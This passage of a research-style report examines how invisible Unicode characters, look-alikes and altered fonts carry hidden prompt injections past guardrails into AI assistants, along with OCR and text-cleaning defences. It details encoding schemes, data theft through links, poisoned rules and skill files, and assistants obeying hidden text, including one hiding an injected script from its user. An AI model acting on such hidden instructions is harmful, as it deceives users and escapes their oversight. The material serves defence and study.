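Look-alikes, zero-width characters, accents, underlining and fullwidth letters fell in between, averaging 44% to 76%. Several of the alterations are obvious to a person, but an attacker who types the prompt directly into a chatbot only has to get past the guardrail, not a human moderator.

### What a "benign" verdict proves

A "benign" verdict means only that the prompt got past the guardrail. To do harm, the prompt also has to work on the model behind it:

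P(attack works) = P(guardrail passes it) × P(model obeys it, given that it passed).

Hackett and colleagues systematically measured only the first probability. They did their own checks of whether altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that this needs more rigorous testing. The perfect score for variation selectors shows why such testing is needed. The guardrail may have had nothing recognizable to classify, and if the model can't decode the hidden bytes, it has no instructions to follow, so "benign" is arguably the right answer.

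The outcome depends on which of the two can recover the attacker's text.

| | Model recovers the instructions | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail recovers them | blocks a real attack | blocks harmless garble |
| Guardrail does not | lets a real attack through | lets harmless garble through |

The other failures in this section have the same cause. A check is useful only if it examines the same text that the next person or program will act on. The phishing filters received a split word while recipients saw a whole one, and the search engines looked for a different string from the one on the user's screen.

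This gap is common in language-model products because the guardrail is usually much smaller than the model (Meta's has 86 million parameters) and may be trained on different data. Improving the model without improving the guardrail can make the problem worse, because a more capable model can recover altered instructions that a weaker one would have missed. Some prompts would then move from the harmless cell of the table to the dangerous one.

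The guardrail study has the same weakness that Shill and Nandi found in tests of detectors. Hackett and colleagues altered only malicious prompts, so a guardrail that rejected every unusual character would have scored well against most of the alterations, even though it would also have rejected much ordinary writing in other languages.

The researchers told the companies about the techniques between February 2024 and April 2025. All the companies agreed to publication, but the paper does not report any fixes.

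### Newer guardrails and current models

Newer guardrails do not necessarily handle altered characters better. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a system that compares prompts with known attacks, and acknowledges that the system has no step for resolving look-alike characters. A few substitutions can make an attack too different from the stored examples for the system to recognize it.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a guardrail trained on altered text, including 6,479 examples with zero-width characters. Its developers did not test it on these characters, so it is unclear how much that training helped. Visible alterations still caused errors. Random capital letters raised the share of harmful requests it missed from 4.1% to 13.6%, and the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged from 1.6% to 19.3%. The extra false alarms could be as much of a problem for a company using the guardrail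 as the missed attacks.

The best evidence on current models comes from *SinoGlyphBench*, which uses 12 language models as moderators of Chinese text. Its alterations are visible but easy to read. Some split a character into its parts, and others build it from similar-looking characters in another script. For example, 加 ("add") can become the two Japanese letters カロ. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them correctly.

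Across 176,916 comparisons of altered and original texts, the alterations raised the rate at which models missed harmful content by 6.1 percentage points and the rate at which they wrongly flagged acceptable content by 4.7 points. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions that had been correct on the original text, yet accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Some of the changed decisions therefore reflect general instability rather than a consistent failure to recognize abuse.

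Two annotators labelled every text as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context, and they agreed only moderately before resolving their differences. Because the correct labels were uncertain, the pattern of errors is more informative than the exact totals. Altering the words that made a text harmful caused more mistakes than altering the words around them, and altering both caused the most.

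## Hidden instructions that language models read

Many language models can read tag characters, and some follow instructions written in them, so a hidden prompt that a guardrail fails to detect may still work on the model the guardrail protects.

### How ASCII smuggling became known

The researcher Riley Goodside pasted ordinary-looking text into ChatGPT, and an invisible instruction in it made the chatbot create a picture with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, according to Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*. Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* says he demonstrated the technique on Twitter on 11 January 2024. Another user soon pointed out that Grok, Twitter's chatbot, had the same weakness. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, followed up on his blog three days after Goodside's post.

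Rehberger added that models can also write tag characters. He built a chatbot that returned whatever a user typed as invisible text between the words START and END. An attacker could therefore use the characters both to bring instructions in and to carry data out. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* calls writing and reading such messages "ASCII smuggling". Rehberger also warned that hidden text weakens the common safeguard of having a person approve an AI's actions beforehand, because the person may copy or approve instructions without seeing them.

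HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws to companies, may have been the first to pay a bounty for such a flaw in its own product. In February 2024, the researchers Joseph Thacker and Hacktus hid tag characters in a bug report. HackerOne's AI assistant then rated the bug as critical and recommended a top reward, according to Croft in *Silent Characters, Loud Breaks*. HackerOne began filtering out the characters and paid the pair $2,500. This was a demonstration, and Cisco found little sign at the time that anyone except researchers was using the technique.

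### Why a model can read tag characters

Goodside showed that ChatGPT could read tag characters but not how it had learned to. Their UTF-8 bytes provide part of the explanation.

| Letter | ASCII byte | UTF-8 bytes of the tag version |
|---|---|---|
| L | 4C | F3 A0 81 8C |
| a | 61 | F3 A0 81 A1 |
| n | 6E | F3 A0 81 AE |

The first three bytes are the same for every letter, and the last is the letter's ASCII byte plus 40 in hexadecimal. Hidden English is therefore written in a very simple cipher that keeps the spelling and word order.

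Cisco, citing the researcher Rich Harang, says models can read tag characters because the tokenizer splits each one into a prefix and the original letter. The bytes don't quite support this. The tag version of L ends in the byte 8C, but an ordinary L is 4C, so even if the tokenizer separates the 8C from the rest, the model still has to map it to L. Rehberger guessed that models had learned to do this from tag characters in their training data, which is plausible, but he gave no examples of such data.

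Related models also differ greatly. The security company Trend Micro tested several Claude models with an automated version of Goodside's trick and reported attack success rates of 12.5% for Claude 3 Opus, 31.25% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 87.5% for the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56.25% for a revised version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate is apparently the share of attempts in which the model followed the hidden text. All four figures are multiples of 1/32, so each may rest on only 32 attempts.

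Models usually need help with other invisible encodings. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), by the security company FireTail, describes hiding text in variation selectors after an emoji. Gemini detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode the word "hello" until the testers explained how. It then carried out hidden commands as well. Grok did so on a second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's chatbot did not. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger found that models also decode such text more reliably when they have a tool for running code.

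### How data could leave Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's work emails and documents. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* shows how an attacker could have used the assistant to steal them.

The attacker sends the victim an email or shares a document containing instructions for Copilot. In Rehberger's demonstration most of this text was visible, but he notes that an attacker could have hidden it in white type or tag characters. When the victim asks Copilot about the message, Copilot follows the instructions and searches for other emails without asking permission. In one test it looked for a login code for Slack, a workplace chat service.

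Copilot then encodes what it found as invisible tag characters and adds them to a link to the attacker's server. The malicious message includes an encoded example that shows Copilot how to do this. The victim sees an ordinary link with a request to click it for details. Clicking sends the whole address to the server, including the invisible characters, which the attacker can decode.

The invisible characters hid the stolen email, which would otherwise have been visible in the link. The user still had to click the link for the attack to work. A year earlier, Rehberger had found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could leak data without a click, by loading an image from an attacker's address, but Microsoft had fixed that flaw.

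Microsoft received the first report of ASCII smuggling on 17 January 2024 and closed it the next day as low severity. It opened a case in February, after Rehberger had demonstrated the whole attack with sales data. The attack no longer worked by July, and he published it in August. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not explain its fix. Removing the links stopped the attack from sending data out, but prompt injection remained possible. Rehberger reports no real victims.

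### Reverse CAPTCHA

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five language models text that people could not see. Each test combined one of 30 trivia questions with a short hidden instruction to reply with a different word. Graves encoded the instruction either in tag characters or in binary, with a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1.

Graves also varied what the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, revealed about the hidden text.

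| Hint level | What the model was told |
|---|---|
| None | nothing about hidden text |
| Code points | which invisible characters were present, and that they encoded an instruction |
| Full | also how to decode them |
| Full, with injection | the same, but the hidden text told the model to ignore its earlier instructions |

The test had 270 cases, of which 240 combined one of two encodings with one of four hint levels and 30 were questions without hidden text. Graves ran every case at least three times on each model, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 answers. An answer counted as compliant only if it gave the hidden word and left out the correct answer.

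The table shows compliance across all the cases with hidden text. The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool.

| Model | No code tool | Code tool | Zero-width binary | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
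| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

With the tool, a model could decode the characters by writing a few lines of code, and most answers that followed the hidden instructions used such code. When Claude Opus 4 had the tool and a hint, it followed the instructions hidden in tag characters every time.

GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions in tag characters, even with the tool and the full decoding rules, but it complied with about 70% of the zero-width messages when it had the tool and a hint. Graves suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokenizers handle the two encodings differently, but did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the model never received the tag characters. Rehberger reported in 2025 that OpenAI removes them before the input reaches the model.

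Graves also concludes that telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less compliant and Claude Sonnet 4 more compliant. This comparison is unfair because all the cases with that instruction came with full hints, while the cases without it seem to have included those with partial hints or none. The hints alone could explain why Sonnet's compliance rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. The drop in Opus's compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% is more convincing because it happened despite the fuller hints.

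### What an attacker with only a document can do

Three quarters of the cases with hidden text included a hint, so the high averages come mostly from models that had been told about the message. Without a hint or a tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%.

An attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot write the system prompt. Graves therefore treats the cases without hints as the realistic test for this attacker, and the cases with hints as a measure of what models can decode when asked. The results with hints could still apply to an attacker who supplies part of an assistant's setup, such as the description of a tool it loads.

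Graves put hints only in the system prompt, but a document can contain its own hint, so the near-zero result may be too reassuring. Rehberger found that a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more reliable on two coding assistants. A reader could notice such a phrase, but it need not look suspicious.

The hidden order also contradicted the user's question. A model may be more willing to follow an instruction that adds to an answer without replacing it, as a test in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) suggests. The test was meant to help teachers catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply unread. The researchers used tag characters at the end of the assignment to tell the chatbot to begin with a reminder about honest work and finish with a fixed code. Claude models up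 to version 4 included the code in every trial, even without a hint.

### Tests of newer models

Aiersilan and colleagues had run 12 trials on each model or group of related models by the end of July 2026. Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B followed the hidden instructions every time. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral's Codestral followed them in fewer than half of their trials, and GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 and Llama 4 never did. The published ratings also draw on earlier reports by other people, so they don't reflect the trial results alone.

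The researchers say that Llama's tokenizers lose the tag characters. That is unlikely for Llama 3, whose tokenizer works on bytes and can represent any character. The model may have received the characters but failed to interpret them, or its hosting service may have removed them. In either case, the user sees an ordinary answer.

They tested newer models around the beginning of August. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden instruction in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of having received it. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden text but did not follow it, and instead told the user that the message contained hidden instructions and summarized them. Companies have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them.

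The researchers also tried adding visible instructions around the pasted assignment. When these said to ignore any instructions inside it, each model followed the hidden text in at most one trial. Asking for an answer without reminders or a closing line was less effective. Gemini 3.6 Flash never followed the hidden text in this case, but the two larger models usually did, Grok 4.5 in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six.

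Both studies placed the hidden text in the user's own message. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) explain in *SoK* that model makers generally want a model to give users' instructions more weight than text in a web page or file, which should have no authority. A hidden instruction in a document may therefore work less often than it did in these tests. But models do not follow this ranking reliably, and researchers have shown hidden instructions working from calendar entries, bug reports and program files.

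Tag characters also survive many ways of sharing documents. Aiersilan and colleagues recovered a hidden 256-byte message intact from Word, Google Docs, email, Slack and three teaching platforms. Posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes lost it. The message also survived in PDFs with a text layer. Li and colleagues, however, had found that PDFs lost most invisible characters, so the outcome probably depends on how the PDF is created.

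### Calendar invitations and Google's refusal

In 2025 FireTail tested six chatbots with tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. Cyber Security News adds that the three that resisted appeared to remove the characters. Anthropic cannot have been removing them everywhere, because Rehberger had recently used them to control coding assistants built on Claude.

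*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by the FireTail researcher vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation that contained hidden text and whose visible title was "Meeting". Gemini, which can read a user's calendar, gave the title as "Meeting. It is optional." With more hidden text, the researcher changed the organizer's name and the meeting link in Gemini's description of the event. The recipient did not have to accept the invitation for this to work.

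FireTail reported the calendar attack to Google on 18 September 2025, but Google took no action. Google said that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning deceiving a person, and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks. It had, however, accepted the underlying behaviour of Gemini as a valid bug when Rehberger reported it in February 2024. Aiersilan and colleagues found that Gemini models still followed instructions written in tag characters in August 2026. The calendar attack was a demonstration, with no known victims.

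### Coding assistants

A coding assistant can edit files and run commands, so a hidden instruction can do more than distort a summary. In an example from Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger asked Jules, an assistant built on Gemini, to work on a GitHub issue, a public note in which anyone can report a problem with a program. The visible text was a request to add a harmless comment to the code, but the issue also contained hidden instructions to add an extra function and to compile and run the program.

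Jules included these steps in its plan and carried them out without a person's approval. The extra steps were readable in the plan, so a careful user could have spotted them. But when a user assigned an issue to Jules by adding a label, Jules copied the text with the hidden characters intact and still invisible.

Rehberger found similar flaws in three other assistants and described them on Embrace The Red in *Amp Code*, *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* and *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. He demonstrated all four attacks in 2025 and reported no real victims.

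| Assistant | What the hidden text made it do | Date reported | Response by the time of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Jules | add a function to a program and run it | 26 May | no fix |
| Windsurf | use a web tool after reading a file that looked empty | 30 May | fixes promised |
| Sourcegraph Amp | find a secret access key and send it to an outside address | 14 June | fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | follow instructions in a file, and run commands by way of a second flaw | 5 July | fixed by 8 August |

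Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, seemed to detect the tag characters but could not interpret them as instructions. The attack worked with Claude, which Windsurf also let users choose. Rehberger considered the assistant's freedom to use tools without asking a more serious flaw than invisible text. An assistant with that freedom may also follow an attacker's visible instruction before anyone reads the file.

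### Rules files and skill files

Developers often give a coding assistant a rules file that describes how to write code for a project, and many copy these files from public collections. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in such a file. When the researchers at Pillar Security asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker's site. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script, and Cursor's reply did not mention it.

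A poisoned rules file affects every later request in the project, and anyone who copies the project also copies the file. Karliner demonstrated the attack in GitHub Copilot too, but reports no case of criminals using it. Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility and did not announce a fix. GitHub gave a similar answer in March 2025, but on 1 May its website began showing a warning on files containing hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who review the file there, but does not stop an assistant from reading the characters.

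Skill files create the same risk. A skill consists of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other companies adopted it. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how Rehberger added hidden text to a copy of an OpenAI skill that gave computer security advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, downloaded and ran a script from his website when he used the altered skill with automatic command approval switched on.

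When he repeated the test on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had made the change on purpose. Anthropic's chat website, claude.ai, had no such protection for skills when he checked at about the same time.

Attackers had already published many malicious skills by then, but apparently none that hid instructions in invisible characters. Rehberger scanned OpenAI's skill collection and a public one for the agent OpenClaw. Apart from ordinary emoji, he found only a few invisible characters, which developers had included to test security scanners.

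### Hidden instructions in real phishing mail

Criminals have since used hidden instructions in real emails. Infosecurity Magazine describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. The message looked like internal mail and carried a password-protected attachment that would have led to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as genuine or urgent in its inbox summary.

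Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a false urgent task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker.

It is unclear how much of this depended on Unicode, because the article does not specify how the campaign hid its instructions. Barracuda listed four common methods: zero-width characters, invisible web formatting, comments in the page code and Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits. If the campaign encoded a message in zero-width characters, Graves's results suggest that most assistants would have needed a hint to read it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no losses.

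Prompt injections, hidden or visible, are still rare on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure shows how many injections used invisible characters.

### Who should prevent it

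Companies disagree about whether users, application developers or model makers should deal with hidden instructions. Cursor and GitHub initially assigned the job to users. GitHub argued that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interprets Google's reply to FireTail as also placing responsibility on users. ramimac's *Spooky Skills* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which strongly recommends using skills only from trusted sources.

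Users cannot review an instruction that their software does not display. They can reasonably be expected to check code before they run it, and in Karliner's demonstration a careful developer could have found the added script, which was visible in the finished web page. But an agent with automatic approval may act on a hidden instruction before there is any result to check. Even a trusted source may unknowingly pass on a poisoned file.

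Google's argument about social engineering applies to the calendar invitation, where someone still has to be fooled by a false organizer or follow a bad link, but not to Jules, which added and ran the attacker's code without anyone being tricked into approving it.

Rehberger would prefer model makers to act, because otherwise every product built on an unprotected model is vulnerable too. He had told all the major ones by early 2024 or soon after. In August 2025, OpenAI was the only one he knew of that removed tag characters before they reached its models, and he understood that Anthropic did not intend to. He argues that application developers have to act if the model maker does not. Claude Opus 5's warning a year later suggests that Anthropic's models, at least, have changed.

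Sourcegraph and Amazon accepted that responsibility and fixed their own products. Amazon's security engineers, quoted by BGR, say critical AI applications should treat such protections as fundamental. Developers are also better placed than model makers to know which text comes from strangers and what their assistant can do with it.

Model makers have the strongest case for acting against tag characters, which have almost no ordinary use outside a few flag emoji. One change by a model maker can protect thousands of applications whose developers have never heard of the problem. Such a change would not be enough for zero-width characters, which many languages need and which GPT-5.2 could decode with a hint and a code tool. Application developers therefore still have to limit what an assistant may do without approval. These limits also protect against visible prompt injection, which most specialists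 now believe they can contain but not eliminate, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

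## Checking the rendered picture instead of the characters

A hidden instruction works because the model receives characters that the display leaves out. Developers can remove this difference by drawing the incoming text as an image, then using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn the image back into characters for the model. Boucher proposed this as a defence against all four classes of imperceptible change. Developers can also compare the OCR output with the original text, or pass the image directly to a model that accepts images.

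### What drawing removes

Suppose a message contains "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, a zero-width space in the middle of the word and a sentence in tag characters after it. The zero-width space and the tag characters don't appear in the picture if the font draws nothing for them. OCR software trained on English will normally read the Cyrillic letter as a Latin a, so the output is plain "paypal". Bidirectional controls lose their effect too, because the software reads letters in the order they appear on the page. This method doesn't need a list of dangerous characters, so it also covers invisible characters that no attacker has used before.

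Boucher tested the defence on Facebook's English-to-French translation model, using 500 altered sentences for each class of attack. His program first applied the bidirectional controls and deletion characters. It then drew the result in the Unifont font and read it with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that he had trained further on that font. Invisible characters, reorderings and deletions no longer had any effect, and most look-alikes failed as well. The first step explains much of the result for reorderings and deletions, because it put the characters in display order and removed the deleted ones before the text was drawn.

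The defence lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 6.2% on unaltered sentences because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary text. It misread look-alikes more often, so the protection weakened as their number grew. Boucher warns that the lost accuracy and extra computing may be unacceptable in some applications. However, developers can add OCR to an existing model without retraining it.

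A one-letter OCR error can leave a translation usable but may invalidate a link, an account number or a line of code. OCR also discards evidence that a security check needs. If an email links to "paypal.com" with a Cyrillic а, OCR returns the real address, and a filter that looks up that address will approve a link that leads elsewhere. A filter should therefore use the picture to judge what a person will understand, and the original characters to judge what a program will do.

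### Accents that OCR misreads

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) attacked systems that read the rendered picture. They added combining marks, such as accents and dots, which change the picture but which people can read past. A search program like the one in *Bad Characters* chose up to five marks for each text. The table shows the effect on Microsoft's OCR model TrOCR, two systems that used TrOCR as a defence, and a translation model that works directly from images of text.

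| System | Measure | No marks | Five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR alone | edits between input and output | 0 | 12 |
| Facebook's translation model behind TrOCR | translation score (chrF) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| IBM's toxicity classifier behind TrOCR | correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Image-based translation model | translation score (chrF) | 57.9 | 24.5 |

Two marks were enough to make the toxicity classifier wrong more often than right. These were the most damaging alterations the search could find for each model, so accents in ordinary writing should do much less harm.

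The researchers also asked 194 people to judge whether 12 altered sentences were toxic. The classifier had mislabelled six of them, and on those six between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants answered correctly. However, this attack lacks the main advantage of the earlier ones because the marks are plainly visible, and a moderator who sees stray accents all over an English comment has a reason to look closer.

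Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text, and say this fully stops the attack. Their search pattern covers only the 112 code points from U+0300 to U+036F, although they count 256 combining marks in Unicode. It also misses accented letters that have a single code point, unless the program converts the text to NFD first. In many languages, deleting accents can also change a word's meaning, as when German *schön* ("beautiful") becomes *schon* ("already"). For such languages they suggest training the model on altered examples instead, though it may then learn to recognize text that people can no longer read.

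Image-based models accept pictures of a fixed size, so a program has to cut long text into pieces, and cutting through a letter causes errors. The font, letter size and cut positions all affect the result, so developers need to specify them along with the model.

An attacker who supplies a scan rather than text has even more freedom, because they can change any pixel. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that tiny changes to an image could alter the OCR output and the results of language programs that used it. The OCR model may also be compromised. *Invisible Threats* (2023) investigates a tampered model that inserts invisible characters into its output when an image contains a secret trigger. A careful developer would clean OCR output like any other text.

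### Harmless characters in an altered font

Boucher's defence draws every text in a font that the developer chose. But web pages and PDF files can bring their own fonts. In TrueType, a common font format, software finds the shape for many code points with a simple sum:

glyph number = (code point + offset) mod 65,536.

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the offset is FFE4 in hexadecimal and the exclamation mark is 21. Their sum is 10005, and dividing by 10000 leaves a remainder of 5, so the software draws glyph number 5. Someone who edits the font can change this table so that the code point for one letter displays another. The stored characters remain ordinary letters, so neither normalization nor the look-alike tables would reveal anything unusual.

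LayerX, a security company, used an altered font to hide dangerous text from AI assistants. Its test page contained video game fan fiction, displayed one pixel high in the background colour, and a string of apparent gibberish. The font drew the gibberish as a readable English message encouraging visitors to take steps that would give an attacker control of their computer.

In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it was. These assistants extracted the page's text without rendering it, so they received a story and some noise. The test used a single page, and it relied on tiny, camouflaged text as well as the font, so a simple check for hidden text might have flagged it. The results don't show how an agent that works from screenshots would respond.

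LayerX then reported the problem to seven companies:

| Company | Outcome | Reason for declining |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | accepted, and fixed according to LayerX | |
| Google | accepted as high priority, then closed on 27 January 2026 | relies too much on social engineering |
| Anthropic | declined | social engineering and the content of answers are out of scope |
| OpenAI | declined | lacks the required impact |
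| Perplexity | declined | a known limitation, and the user has to run the commands |
| xAI | declined | problems with models are out of scope |
| Dia | declined | no automatic data theft or unauthorized action |

The companies are right that the page cannot harm anyone until a person follows its instructions. But the person had asked for advice to avoid being deceived, and the assistant's answer made the deception more convincing. LayerX also suggested that an assistant should not declare a page safe if it cannot examine how the page looks, a remedy that requires no rendering.

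### Altered fonts in PDF files

The same trick in PDF files is much older. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used it against three kinds of service that extract text from PDFs. They rebuilt the system that a computer networking conference used to assign papers to reviewers, and showed that an author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer by changing the words underneath the visible ones. They also disguised ten published papers so that Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, reported a believable similarity of 5% to 15%. When they submitted five papers with gibberish underneath to search engines, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo indexed the gibberish, but the attack failed on Google. These services may have changed since 2017.

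With language models, the text under the visible words can also contain instructions. Xiong and colleagues hid messages in web pages and PDFs and counted how often the messages influenced a model's answer. Company slogans succeeded 46.67% of the time in web pages and 70% in PDFs, while political views succeeded 20% and 63.33% of the time. They suspect that the markup in web pages interfered with the hidden text. The samples may be small, since all four percentages are consistent with as few as 30 attempts each, but the gap between the formats is large. In a second experiment, they tried to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet email an attacker private details from earlier in a conversation. Success varied with the sensitivity of the details and the wording of the instruction.

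*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applied the technique to scientific papers, where an instruction to an AI reviewer can appear on the page as a copyright notice. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested PDFs with altered fonts on six platforms. Most systems that extracted the text were vulnerable, but those that used OCR were robust. These results are good evidence for checking the rendered page, as long as the program renders it with the document's own fonts.

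A PDF can also rearrange text without special characters, because the file can give each letter its own position. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, gives the example of "parrot", whose letters can be rearranged to spell "raptor". A program can recover the visible order without OCR by sorting letters by their position on the page, but sorting does not detect an altered font.

### How much a comparison costs

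*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) limits its use of OCR by first searching the extracted text for passages that resemble known suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It then renders only the parts of the page containing those passages and runs OCR on them. It treats words that are in the stored passage but not in the picture as hidden, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious phrase.

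Murray ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It raised three alarms, all false, on 0.092% of the papers. On a 2021 laptop it averaged 68 seconds per paper, or about 62 hours for the whole conference. That is reasonable for a journal or an employer, but too slow for a chatbot that has to answer immediately.

The tool also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained them, and did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible. This result overstates what the tool can detect, because Murray had collected many of the documents by searching for phrases like those on the tool's list. An instruction in unfamiliar words might never reach the OCR stage, and the message on LayerX's page would not, because its stored characters were gibberish. To detect that message, a program has to draw the whole page and also examine *P* \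 *T*, the words that appear in the picture but not in the text.

OCR can also read text that people cannot see. Tesseract could recognize letters in almost the same white as the page, so the tool would have treated hidden text as visible. Murray solved this by blurring faint areas before recognition.

Markwood and colleagues found a way to detect altered fonts with less computation. A paper may contain 50,000 to 75,000 characters, but its fonts supply only 100 to 2,000 different ones, so their program draws each of these once and checks whether its shape matches its code point. Unaltered characters can also fail the check because OCR may read, for example, the Icelandic letter þ as a p, so the researchers gave the program a list of such pairs. The method won't find white text or words behind a picture, because their fonts are normal.

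Wermelinger, who works for a maker of PDF software, ranks the general options for PDFs as follows. The ratings are his judgement, not measurements.

| Method | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known hiding tricks | low | fast |
| Extract letters by position | medium | fast |
| Draw the page and remove content with no visible effect | high | slow |
| Draw the page and use OCR | very high | very slow |

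### When to compare, and which mismatches remain

The comparison is worth the time it takes when a stranger supplies a formatted document and a mistake would be serious, as with a job application, a paper under review or a page that an assistant has to declare safe. It adds little for plain text, because a chat message usually has no font, colours or positions of its own, and character-level cleaning removes most of the same tricks much faster.

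A mismatch does not prove an attack. Sans AI, a tool from the Australian university RMIT, deliberately creates one to keep writing away from AI companies. MacWright (2026) found in *Sans AI* that the tool's web version replaces letters with private-use code points, which have no standard meaning, and supplies a font that draws them as normal text. It also adds an invisible notice telling AI systems not to use the page. A comparison would flag every such page. The authors may have good intentions, but screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, cannot interpret the letters either.

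Accessibility features cause mismatches in the other direction. PDFs can contain image descriptions and replacement text for screen readers, neither of which appears on the page. Wermelinger shows that an attacker can put instructions in this text. A program that keeps only the OCR output drops those instructions, but it also loses the legitimate descriptions.

People and software can still read text differently when both start from the same picture. Mixfont's *Decoy Font* draws each letter as a thin outline over a blurred shape of another letter. The outlines spell one message up close, and the blurred shapes spell another from a distance. Image models tend to recognize the outlines, so a person across the room may read a different message than the model does.

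Ghost Font is an animation of drifting dots that spells words through movement alone, and any single frame looks like random noise. Financial Express' *What is the Ghost Font?* reports that the font's creator tested leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and none could read it. But one user got Sol to read a message by telling it which way the dots were moving, and another wrote a program that tracked the motion and then applied ordinary OCR.

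## Cleaning and checking text before it reaches a model

Cleaning a message's characters directly is much faster than rendering the message as an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so it suits chat and other plain text. A cleaning program runs several steps that each repair a different kind of alteration, and the order of the steps affects the result.

### One word, step by step

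Suppose a filter looks for the word "funding" in emails, and an attacker writes it with a fullwidth f (U+FF46), a tag character after the first n (U+E0020) and a Cyrillic і (U+0456). The recipient still reads "funding", though the f looks slightly wide.

| Step | The word after this step | What the step would miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Decode strictly | U+FF46, u, n, U+E0020, d, U+0456, n, g | everything, because all three characters are valid |
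| Remove invisible characters | U+FF46, u, n, d, U+0456, n, g | fullwidth f, Cyrillic і |
| Normalize to NFKC | f, u, n, d, U+0456, n, g | tag character, Cyrillic і |
| Compute the skeleton | f, u, n, d, i, n, g | fullwidth f, unless the look-alike table lists it |

Decoding comes first because the other steps work on code points. Removal comes before normalization because an invisible character can keep two characters from being combined. If a zero-width space stands between an e and its accent, normalization leaves them separate, and deleting the space afterwards leaves text that is no longer normalized. The skeleton comes after NFKC because the two map some characters differently. NFKC turns the old long s (ſ) into an s, whereas computing the skeleton first would turn it into an f.

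The filter runs last, and the model must receive exactly the text that the filter checked. In this example, that text still contains the Cyrillic і, because the skeleton is used only for comparison. The match shows that the word imitates "funding". The program can block the message, flag it, or replace the і with a Latin i and run the filter on the repaired text. If the program repaired only the filter's copy, the model would receive the original word, which the filter had not checked.

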